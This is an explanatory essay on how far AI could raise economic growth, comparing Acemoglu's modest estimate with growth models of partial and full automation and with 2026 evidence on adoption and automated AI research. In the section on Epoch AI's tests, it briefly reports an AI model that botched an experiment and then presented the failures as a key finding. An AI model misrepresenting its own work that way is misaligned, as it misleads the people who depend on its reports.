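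The experiment's results on quality may matter more for stronger AI. On analytical and writing tasks, the best models working alone got average grades above 6 out of 7. People using AI averaged about 4.3, whichever model they used. They improved weak models' drafts but made strong models' drafts worse. Experiments with assisted workers, including the ones behind Acemoglu's 27 percent, could therefore miss much of what a firm would gain by letting a strong model do the task alone.

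### Better machines and new tasks

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok objects that Acemoglu describes four ways for AI to raise productivity but estimates only two, leaving out new tasks and improvements in tasks that machines already do.

Acemoglu defends the first omission by citing Eloundou and colleagues, who found that work more exposed to AI tends to be less exposed to robots. Tabarrok replies that the technology behind language models also helps train robots, steer cars and detect credit card fraud. He adds that electricity, machine tools and cheap steel mostly improved processes that machines already performed, and that they brought the fastest growth in US history.

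Capital earns 43 percent of income in US private business. If AI saved 14.4 percent on the tasks behind that income, the formula would add another 6.2 percent to TFP, nine times Acemoglu's estimate. Nobody has measured such a saving, so this shows only how much omitting it could matter.

Continued improvement in machines matters more as AI gets stronger and machines do more of the work. In the earlier calculation, growth stopped once AI had removed all labor costs only because theilustration assumed machines then stopped improving. If machines did all the work and its cost kept falling by 5 percent a year, TFP would rise by about 5 percent a year for as long as that continued.

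Acemoglu agrees that new tasks matter. He told Cowen that 40 to 50 percent of work in today's US labor market is related to new tasks. He gave Lichtenberg the example of podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news.

Tabarrok considers it one-sided to leave out good new tasks, since Acemoglu does estimate the harm from bad ones, such as manipulative advertising. That harm isn't part of the 0.66 percent, so it doesn't explain why the number is low. Acemoglu's doubt that the industry will focus on new tasks is a better argument, but it concerns what companies choose to build, so it would be weaker for AI that could do nearly any work, including work nobody has thought of yet. Tabarrok thinks the biggest omission is faster science.

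### Tasks that depend on one another

Acemoglu's formula adds up savings task by task, as if automating one task had no effect on the others. Philip Trammell argues in *Workflows and Automation* that tasks often come bundled into jobs because doing one makes a person better at the rest. Workers may keep doing a task that AI could do to stay good at the tasks it can't.

Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes an example of a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. If AI writes the code, the programmer saves half a day of coding but has to debug unfamiliar code, which is harder. If debugging takes 50 percent longer, the net saving is a quarter of a day, and if it takes twice as long, there is no saving. Once AI can also debug, the whole day becomes free. Automating debugging then saves three times as much time as automating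 coding did in the first case, and accounts for the entire saving in the second.

Trammell expects a similar effect across jobs. If machines learn from experience and share what they learn, automating two jobs could be worth more than twice as much as automating one. His argument helps explain why capable models have had little effect on productivity so far, and it implies that the effect could grow quickly later.

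*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the time it takes to check AI's work. In its example, a job has five steps and AI does the middle three. A person checks only the result of the fourth step, so the second and third need no human time. If the steps AI could do were scattered, someone would have to check each one. In documented business processes, firms do give AI less of the work it could handle when those steps are scattered.

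A long chain is useful only if AI rarely fails at any step. If failures are independent, a chain of ten steps succeeds 60 percent of the time when each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, and 90 percent of the time when each step succeeds 99 percent of the time. That small improvement per step could be enough for a firm to check only the final result instead of every step. Adding up the savings on separate steps would miss most of that gain.

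## What do growth models give when automation is partial?

Unlike the task formula, growth models track an economy year by year as machines take over more tasks. The same model can therefore give ordinary or explosive growth, depending on how far and how fast automation goes.

### Tasks ranked by complexity

Korinek and Suh break human work into very small tasks. The O\*NET database counts "teach theories of economics" as one task, but they count recalling a theory, preparing slides and noticing how students react as separate tasks. They rank tasks by complexity, preferably measured by how much computation a machine needs for each. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially as computing improves.

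Machines will eventually be able to do every task if task complexity has a maximum, perhaps because the brain's computing power is finite. Otherwise, some work will always remain for people. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* explains that the distribution of task complexity is the main difference between the four scenarios.

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Output growth | Wages |
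|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | About 2% a year | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Run out in 20 years | Rises to 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out in 5 years | Rises to 18% a year, but sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many go quickly, but a long tail remains | Fast at first, then back toward 2% | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

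The 18 percent comes from a standard formula for how fast households choose to let their consumption grow:

$$g = \frac{A-\delta-\rho}{\eta} = \frac{0.50-0.10-0.04}{2} = 18\%$$

Here $A$ is what a unit of capital produces in a year once machines can do everything, $\delta$ is depreciation, $\rho$ is people's impatience, and $\eta$ measures how much they dislike uneven consumption. To sustain this growth, households must save 56 percent of output, well above the 40 percent that some East Asian countries have reached. Growth would be 10 percent a year if they saved 40 percent and zero if they saved 20 percent.

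After full automation, a worker earns the same as a unit of capital. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, that is just over a third of the starting wage, and it stays there while output keeps growing.

Korinek and Suh's model also shows that automation raises output little without investment. If machines became able to do every task overnight but nobody built any more of them, output would rise by only 31 percent. In the baseline AGI scenario, machines automate half of the remaining human tasks in the first ten years. Output would then be about 31 percent higher if firms added no capital, and 3.5 times as high if they could instantly install all the capital they wanted. Korinek and Suh prove that output in the model stays between these two extremes. The doubling that Acemoglu attributed to them falls within that range.

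### Steady automation gives steady growth

Business as usual resembles an earlier model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones (who reviewed Davidson's report) and Charles Jones. In both, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Workers then concentrate on fewer tasks and get more of each done. As long as capital is plentiful, output per worker grows at about

$$g \approx \frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

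where $x$ is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Korinek and Suh set $\sigma$ at 0.5, so an $x$ of 1 percent gives growth of 2 percent.

Faster automation gives faster growth, until capital becomes the limit.

| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run output growth | Long-run wage growth |
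|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% |
| More than 18% | 18% | 0% |

So their model can produce 18 percent growth even if people always have some tasks left, as long as those tasks shrink by at least 9 percent a year. Wages do best at exactly that rate. In the baseline AGI scenario, the remaining human tasks decline in a straight line to zero, so machines take over 5 percent of what remains in the first year, 10 percent in the eleventh and 20 percent in the sixteenth.

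Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, emphasize the limits that Baumol's cost disease puts on growth. They conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They also find that explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates both ordinary production and research. However, their model assumes that machines don't get any better at a task after they take it over. Charles Jones later changed that assumption, which had a large effect on the results.

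### What automation has contributed since 1950

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat tasks as weak links, meaning that every task is necessary and the slowest to improve hold back total output. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) traces this idea in economics to a 1993 model by Michael Kremer, partly inspired by the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

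In Jones and Tonetti's model, either people or machines can do each task, and both can improve over time. Firms switch to a machine when it becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. By contrast, Acemoglu counts a cost saving when AI takes over a task and then holds that saving fixed.

The model splits past TFP growth into a part that would have occurred anyway and an extra part from machines improving faster than people:

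$$g_{\text{TFP}} = g_{\text{people and other}} + s_K \times (\text{machines' lead}) = -0.1 + 0.35 \times 3.6 \approx 1.2\%$$

These are annual averages for US private business from 1950 to 2023, and $s_K$ is capital's share of income. People barely improved at individual tasks, after allowing for education. Jones and Tonetti guess that a graduate today would not be much better at writing essays without a computer than a graduate in 1950.

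Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, when machines did about a third of all tasks. The machines would have kept improving at those tasks, but the tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell to almost zero instead of reaching 42 percent. Further improvements would then have hardly mattered. By their estimate, at least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared.

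That number depends on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate what fraction of them machines did in each decade. Its estimates for private business rise from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, which implies that machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks a year. If the true rate was half that, machines' lead over people could have been as small as 0.1 points a year, and Jones and Tonetti don't estimate the lost growth in that case. They warned in a January version of the paper that this step was the weakest part of their results.

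The result also depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. At 0.1 the lost growth is at least 57 percent, and at 0.5 it is 134 percent, meaning that TFP would have fallen. Most studies of capital and labor as a whole find values above 0.3, but Jones and Tonetti point out that those values include firms' ability to automate more tasks, so the estimates are an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. They also cite the history of computers. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income going to computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen as computing got cheaper.

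### Why the last weak links matter most

Jones and Tonetti estimate that output would rise by about 18 percent if AI did all cognitive work, which is worth a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. This assumes that the workers it replaces contribute nothing elsewhere. The gain would be much larger if they could move to the remaining tasks, as the last column shows.

| Share of the economy's costs that becomes free | Output if nobody moves | Output if everything freed up moves to the remaining tasks |
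|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| Half | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times |

Both columns use an elasticity of 0.3. In each, raising automation from 90 to 99 percent multiplies output by more than raising it from 0 to 50 percent. When people do only 10 percent of the work, that work limits total output. Even if software code is free, for example, someone still has to install the wiring. Automating most of the remaining work removes most of the limit.

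Conversable Economist reports a similar calculation from an essay Charles Jones published in the summer of 2026, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent. The formula gives that result if the elasticity is 0.2 and displaced workers don't move to other work. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same AI would double GDP. The 19 percent gain is therefore small both because the elasticity is low and because the calculation includes no benefit from displaced workers. Jones and Tonetti's full growth model does let workers move.

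### Growth if AI continues past patterns

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. Ideas improve machines, better machines automate more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They call this feedback a flywheel, and the weak links slow it down.

In their first case, AI continues the historical pattern in private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, people are 13 percent richer than they would be if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

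Because nobody knows whether machines will eventually do everything, Jones and Tonetti consider three scenarios. In the first, machines do all tasks from some date on. In the second, people's share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. In the third, 3 percent of tasks always need people. Income is almost the same in all three for the next 75 years, then diverges. Under full automation, growth becomes explosive, but this takes about two centuries, according to Balsinde (2026) in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of their February talk. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks.

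The middle ending is the surprising one. Its long-run growth rate is 19 percent a year, close to Korinek and Suh's 18 percent, but the economy takes so long to approach it that the first 75 years look ordinary. Whether growth settles down or explodes in this ending depends on a measure of how strongly progress feeds on itself:

$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5\% + x/(1-\sigma)}{3\%}$$

The 0.5 percent is the rate at which people themselves improve, and 3 percent is the starting growth rate of total output. If $\Phi$ is above one, growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti calculate 0.95 for the historical case, just below the threshold, so modest changes to the inputs make a large difference in the very long run. With the other numbers unchanged, an elasticity of 0.5 would raise $\Phi$ to about 1.3, while an elasticity of 0.2 would lower it to about 0.9 and reduce long-run growth to around 7 percent.

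Jones and Tonetti's baseline elasticity was 0.5 in their slides from early January and 0.3 in their March paper, and a reader of a later version quotes 0.2. Their forecast for this century has changed much less than these revisions might suggest. The January paper forecast that income in 2060 would be 19 percent above trend, and the March paper forecast 13 percent.

### Growth if everything improves like computers

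In the second case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6. At first, machines take over about 4 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

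The simulation starts around 2020, but US growth since then has been closer to 2 percent than to 4.2 percent. So 2060 is better read as about 40 years after machines everywhere begin to improve this quickly. Charles Jones (2026) raised the numbers for this case in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, slides for a talk in May, and growth now reaches 13 percent by 2040.

"Infinite" describes the equations, not anything people would experience. Suppose income takes ten years to double, then eight years to double again, then 6.4, with each doubling taking 20 percent less time than the last. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 50 years in total, so income would pass every finite number before year 50. Jones and Tonetti's model has no land, minerals or energy that could run short and slow growth before then. When Korinek and Suh add minerals that earn 10 percent of income to their business-as-usual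 scenario, output eventually stops growing, even though machines keep taking over tasks.

The explosion comes late because people's tasks limit output until very few of them remain. In the historical case, machines already do 81 percent of tasks, and the economy grows at 2 percent. Once machines do essentially everything, output depends on the number and quality of machines, and both can grow. Jones writes in the abstract of his essay that faster growth requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links". Not every link has to be automated. In the computer case, growth reaches several times its usual rate well before people run out of tasks, and income still becomes infinite if people's share of tasks approaches zero without reaching it.

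### Why the models disagree about partial automation

In Epoch AI's GATE simulation, world growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Jones and Tonetti pair 2 percent growth with machines doing 81 percent of tasks, but their share includes everything machines have taken over, such as threshing grain and painting cars. GATE's share includes only tasks that AI can do, and the model treats ordinary machinery separately. If AI took over 30 percent of the tasks people still do, Jones and Tonetti's figure would rise only from 81 to about 87 percent.

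The more important difference is speed. At the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year, machines would need about 21 years to take over 30 percent of the remaining tasks. Suppose AI did it in five years instead, which works out to about 7 percent a year. The rule $x/(1-\sigma)$ then gives these growth rates:

| | Elasticity of 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | Elasticity of 0.6 (roughly GATE's default) |
|---|---|---|
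| 30% of human tasks in 21 years | 2.4% a year | 4.3% a year |
| 30% of human tasks in five years | 10% a year | 18% a year |

The fast case with GATE's elasticity comes close to GATE's result. Moving to the fast case raises growth about fourfold, while switching to GATE's elasticity less than doubles it. Someone who accepts Jones and Tonetti's weak links could therefore still expect double-digit growth for a few years if AI spread quickly enough.

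The rule also assumes that firms have enough machines to do the tasks AI can handle. GATE's planner ensures this by investing years in advance. Jones and Tonetti's economy always invests 20 percent of output in capital of all kinds, however profitable machines become. That share would be too small to produce any growth in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, where machines never improve. Jones and Tonetti's economy can still grow explosively because its machines improve every year.

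Korinek and Suh also have a version of their model that includes research. In it, growth explodes once machines do enough of the work in research and production, while people still do the rest. That version sets the elasticity at one, well above Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, so the two results do not contradict each other.

### Coey's objections

Dominic Coey (2026) criticizes the January version of Jones and Tonetti's paper in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. He considers the model a reasonable account of past automation, but thinks nothing in it is specific to AI and that an economist ten years earlier would have recognized all its parts.

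One of Coey's objections is to the assumption that new ideas improve machines by the same percentage at every task. Companies have a strong incentive to work on the bottlenecks, because improving them is more profitable. Jones makes a similar point in his slides, noting that weak links earn high returns. But companies had this incentive in 1950 as well, so the historical automation rate already includes its effect. Coey's objection therefore holds only if AI makes it easier than before to direct research at bottlenecks.

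He suggests that it might, and that AI could also make research more productive by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. Jones and Tonetti take their values for this from past research and assume that ideas get much harder to find as knowledge accumulates, with the parameter $\phi$ set to −2. If AI raised $\phi$ to −1, $\Phi$ in the historical case would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. The dates would also change, but calculating by how much would require a new simulation.

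Coey also notes that the model has only one stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI research that mainly improves AI, which is the feedback Davidson and colleagues emphasize. This is probably his strongest point, since software could improve quickly for years before the rest of the economy did.

Coey's proposal to add digital workers would change less. Machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task they are good enough to do, so a digital worker is a machine that becomes good at many tasks at about the same time. His last suggestion is to let machines help people with the bottleneck tasks. In the model, better computers don't make workers any better at the tasks they still do themselves, although many people currently use AI to help with such tasks.

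Coey admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them. Neither Jones nor Tonetti seems to have replied to him, but the paper's next version, dated less than three weeks after his post, added the case based on the computer industry. That case allows for much faster automation but keeps the single stock of ideas and the historical values for research.

### McCluskey on robots

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, heard Charles Jones speak at the Manifest forecasting conference and largely accepts Jones's model. But he expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest case. He thinks nearly all of the difference comes from when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. McCluskey expects this by around 2030, and reads Jones's slower case as implying the 2040s or later.

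Jones and Tonetti list jobs that people will probably still do for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these that are needed for economic growth. He argues that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect of AI that can learn many different tasks.

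McCluskey also claims that Jones's slow growth comes almost entirely from the low elasticity, not the automation rate. The arithmetic above suggests otherwise, since raising the elasticity from 0.2 to 0.6 only doubles growth at a given speed of automation. But he is right that the elasticity between human and machine tasks stops mattering once no human tasks are left. He expects other things, such as energy, to limit growth then. People can build power stations much faster than they can raise and train workers, so an energy limit would allow faster growth, at least until land or materials ran short.

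His case therefore depends on when capable robots arrive. His evidence is mostly about cognitive work, such as the growing length of tasks that AI can complete, and he asserts that the pattern extends to physical work. In support, he cites two robotics papers that show progress in handling objects but provide little evidence about the cost of a robot electrician. Jones points to self-driving cars, which have not finished replacing human drivers more than 20 years after the 2005 desert race organized by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Jones and Tonetti consider their two cases extremes and expect the actual path to mix them.

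## Which developments would turn the small forecast into the large one?

Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while GATE's default run reaches growth of 30 percent a year. A forecaster would have to change six assumptions to get from Acemoglu's number to GATE's.

| Assumption | Acemoglu's estimate | Models of explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | About 20% of US work | Nearly all work, including physical work |
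| Whether it costs less than labor | On 23% of the tasks it can do | On nearly everything |
| How fast firms adopt it | Slowly, especially small firms | Without delay |
| Where the extra output goes | Capital grows in step with output | Into chips and machines for as long as they pay |
| Who does research | People, with no large effect from AI within ten years | Machines, in many of the models |
| Whether remaining human tasks limit output | Hardly matters for a small change | They shrink toward zero |

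Some models predict fast growth without one or two of these developments. Erdil and Besiroglu, for instance, get 30 percent growth from cheap machine workers even if technology does not improve. But what AI can do, what it costs and how many firms use it only determine how much of the economy it affects. Growth stays fast after that only if the economy keeps building machines or improving them.

### Doing the whole task

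Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, objects that Aghion and Bunel, like Acemoglu, "effectively assume that AI will not get any better". This is a little unfair to Acemoglu, whose exposure ratings allow for better products. But he based his estimate of cost savings on experiments with GPT-3.5 and similar systems, and models have improved greatly since then.

Epoch AI has tested whether AI models can do its own staff's work, such as designing charts and planning research projects. It grades them by the standards it applies to employees, and a score of 100 percent means that Epoch could safely hand over the task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models in the first round, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. In the November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real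 work?*, Hong reports that none of six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, with an average of 82 percent.

The 82 percent figure is not the share of the work that AI has automated. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work in the first round if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models, and somebody who knew the subject had to catch the mistake.

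But once a model meets the standard, the effect on a task can be sudden. Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. Models could therefore improve for years with little effect on output and then quickly take over many tasks. Epoch AI's Anson Ho had tried to automate his job in February. AI failed every task, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

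All of this is office work. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at about a third of GDP. With their elasticity of 0.3, output would rise to 1.8 times its old level if AI made all cognitive work free and the displaced workers were equally useful elsewhere. Spread over ten years, that is an extra 6 percent a year, so a decade of very fast growth might not require robots. If the displaced workers did no other work, the gain would be only 1.7 percent a year.

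Growth beyond that depends on machines for physical work. If a robot that could replace a builder or a nurse cost $100,000, the price Erdil and Besiroglu mention for a far simpler welding robot, 80 million of them would cost $8 trillion, or roughly a quarter of one year's US GDP. That would be enough robots to replace about half of American workers. Financing them is possible, but the factories to build them don't exist. If manufacturers built a million in the first year, reaching 80 million would take more than six years with production doubling every year, or about 12 years with production growing 30 percent a year. McCluskey thinks the robots will be ready by around 2030. If they aren't, mass production would have to start later.

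### Paying less than a worker costs

*The Epoch Brief* for October 8 (Stewart, 2026) describes an Epoch AI report which found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. But the newest models are expensive. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2 already costs too much to be worth using for many tasks, and they expect AI's effects to become even more uneven across the economy.

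So a task may become possible for AI a year or two before it becomes profitable. Acemoglu's main estimate leaves out tasks that become profitable later, because he holds the profitable share at 23 percent even as computing gets cheaper. The evidence since 2024 clearly contradicts that assumption, but even a share of 100 percent would raise his ten-year gain only to 2.9 percent.

Kan and colleagues designed their benchmark, GDPx, around fields where the best models are most valuable, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate, and they criticize other benchmarks for choosing fields by their share of GDP. Their approach is a sensible way to track frontier capabilities, but a growth forecast depends on GDP shares. A forecaster could learn little about the other 99 percent of the economy from excellent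 results in quantitative trading.

The price of the model also leaves out the cost of checking its work. Labor accounts for 53.5 percent of costs on the tasks in Acemoglu's estimate, so halving the total cost of a task requires removing 93 percent of the labor, even if the AI is free. For a job that used to take ten hours, that leaves a person about 40 minutes to give instructions, check the result and fix mistakes. Work that meets 65 or 82 percent of the standard will often need more time than that.

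### Use by firms

The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. By December 2026 the share was about a quarter, according to Fortune. Older figures are much lower, partly because the survey question changed. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI used in any business function. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that adoption under the old wording had risen by 68 percent, or 3.9 percentage points, in a year, which implies a level of just under 10 percent. Under the new wording it was about 18 percent at the end of 2025, so joining the two series would make adoption appear to almost double within months.

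A count of firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a paper based on the same survey, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment. But 57 percent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Acemoglu's expectation that small firms would lag looks right so far. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* notes that use rose between December and May among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

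Surveys of workers give higher numbers. Gallup found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, though only 16 percent used it daily. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before. However, profit is a poor measure of productivity. If every law firm drafts contracts in half the time, competition may force them to pass the saving on to clients, so productivity rises while profits stay the same.

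Customers' spending on AI is growing much faster than the number of firms using it. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate early in 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined rate would rise even if neither company sped up.

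### The speed required

In Acemoglu's estimate, tasks worth 4.6 percent of GDP become cheaper over ten years, or 0.46 percent of GDP a year. To find the pace that a larger forecast needs, divide the extra growth by the saving on each task:

$$\text{share of GDP newly affected each year} = \frac{\text{extra annual TFP growth}}{\text{cost saving per task}}$$

For one extra percentage point at Acemoglu's saving of 14.4 percent, that is $0.01/0.144$, or about 7 percent of GDP every year.

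| Extra TFP growth per year | Newly affected GDP per year, 14.4% saving | Newly affected GDP per year, 50% saving | Years until no tasks are left, 50% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points (Acemoglu) | 0.46% | 0.13% | About 760 |
| 0.5 points | 3.5% | 1% | 100 |
| 1 point | 6.9% | 2% | 50 |
| 10 points | 69% | 20% | 5 |
| 28 points | Impossible | 56% | Under 2 |

At the 14.4 percent saving, adding one percentage point a year to growth would require AI to spread 15 times as fast as Acemoglu expects, and it would reach all of his exposed tasks in less than three years. At a 50 percent saving, reaching them all would take ten years. Sustaining the extra point for a decade would therefore require either much larger savings than the early experiments found or many more exposed tasks.

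These figures are for total factor productivity (TFP). If capital grows at the same rate as output, as in Acemoglu's simplest case, one extra percentage point of GDP growth requires only 0.57 points of TFP growth, which lowers the 6.9 percent to about 4 percent.

The last column is a little too pessimistic, because halving all costs doubles output instead of raising it by 50 percent. Doubling output would sustain ten extra points of growth a year for about seven years, not five, or 30 percent growth for less than three. By either calculation, cheaper tasks alone raise growth only briefly. After that, growth has to come from more machines or from machines that keep getting better.

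### Putting the gains back into machines

In the models of explosive growth, firms spend much of the extra output on digital workers, whose own output pays for the next batch.

Part of the AI industry already looks like this. The amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* for November 11. Revenue has been growing faster than 2.5-fold a year, so customers could in principle pay for an increasing share of the expansion. But companies can also buy chips with borrowed money or profits from other businesses, so a building boom does not prove that the chips pay for themselves.

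It also doesn't prove that the chips replace workers. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, growth reaches 30 percent because each dollar of capital yields $1.50 of output a year. In an economy whose capital is worth three years of output, each dollar yields 33 cents. If chips were moving the whole economy closer to $1.50, the return on capital would be rising well beyond the AI industry, and owners of capital would be receiving a larger share of national income. In a 2021 paper on whether an economic singularity was near, William Nordhaus looked for such signs, including faster growth and a rising capital share. Cunningham reports that Nordhaus found little evidence of them.

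The possible number of digital workers is already large. Stewart gives Epoch AI's upper bound for the number of AI agents that could soon exist as nearly 2 billion, provided they run on cheap models. The world has roughly 3.5 billion human workers. If each agent could do an average person's job, and nobody built any more equipment for them, the standard production formula would give a rise in world output of about 35 percent:

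$$\left(\frac{3.5+2}{3.5}\right)^{2/3} \approx 1.35$$

That would be the largest economic event in generations, but it would be a one-time rise in the level of output. Explosive growth would require the number of agents, and the equipment they use, to keep growing by 30 percent a year. The calculation also greatly overstates the gain, because an agent cheap enough to run by the billion is less capable than the models that failed Epoch AI's tests.

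### Faster AI research at Anthropic

Evidence on automated research has changed more in 2026 than evidence on any of the other assumptions. The independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI.

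The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. Including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4 times. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit one sudden jump with no lasting change of pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are added. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

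Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the study, asks how much faster researchers must be working to double the pace. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she starts from the fact that models improve for two reasons, more computing power and better algorithms:

$$g_{\text{capability}} = g_{\text{computing}} + g_{\text{algorithms}}$$

Researchers mainly affect the second term. If algorithms used to supply half of all progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra widens this to a factor of 2 to 3 because the speed-up is uncertain.

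Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of labor when experiments stay fixed. Labor must then become 4 to 9 times as productive to double or triple research output. She raises this to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times, though people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

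Her calculation uses an elasticity of substitution of one between labor and experiments. If the elasticity were 0.5, no amount of labor could more than double research output. So if AI has made algorithms improve 2.5 or 3 times as fast with the same computing power for experiments, the bottleneck in AI research is weaker than the ones Jones and Tonetti assume for the economy. If the true acceleration is closer to 1.1 or 1.4 times, we can't draw that conclusion.

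Anthropic's own figures rise even more steeply. The company says Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Campbell (2026) reports the headline figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains how it is tracked. The figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and has plausibly almost fully automated it by the end of that year. Extending a six-month trend that far assumes that the last quarter of the work is no harder to automate than the first.

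Early results from Epoch AI's test, however, indicate that AI cannot yet automate AI research (Owen, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). This is compatible with METR's finding, because a tool can make a researcher several times faster long before it can replace one. But the strongest growth results, including the explosion within six years that Davidson and colleagues find, come from full automation of software research.

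### From a faster lab to a faster economy

Doubling the speed of AI research adds almost nothing to GDP directly. If the research amounted to half a percent of GDP, then by Hulten's theorem, making it twice as productive would give a one-time increase in total output of less than half a percent. Any large effect has to come from using the better models in the rest of the economy.

Getting better models sooner would help, but less than "doubling" suggests. If AI had the effect in five years that Acemoglu expects in ten, his estimated gain would rise from 0.07 to 0.13 percentage points a year. The same speedup would raise Aghion and Bunel's from about 0.7 to 1.4. Firms would also have to adopt AI twice as fast, and METR's study doesn't cover adoption outside Anthropic. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complicated work.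 Models did worst on that kind of work at Epoch AI.

A single doubling is therefore consistent with ordinary growth, but repeated doublings would not be. Cotra argues that if each gain speeds up the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A forecaster who accepted that could reasonably drop most of Acemoglu's limits on what AI can do, though limits on building factories and robots would remain.

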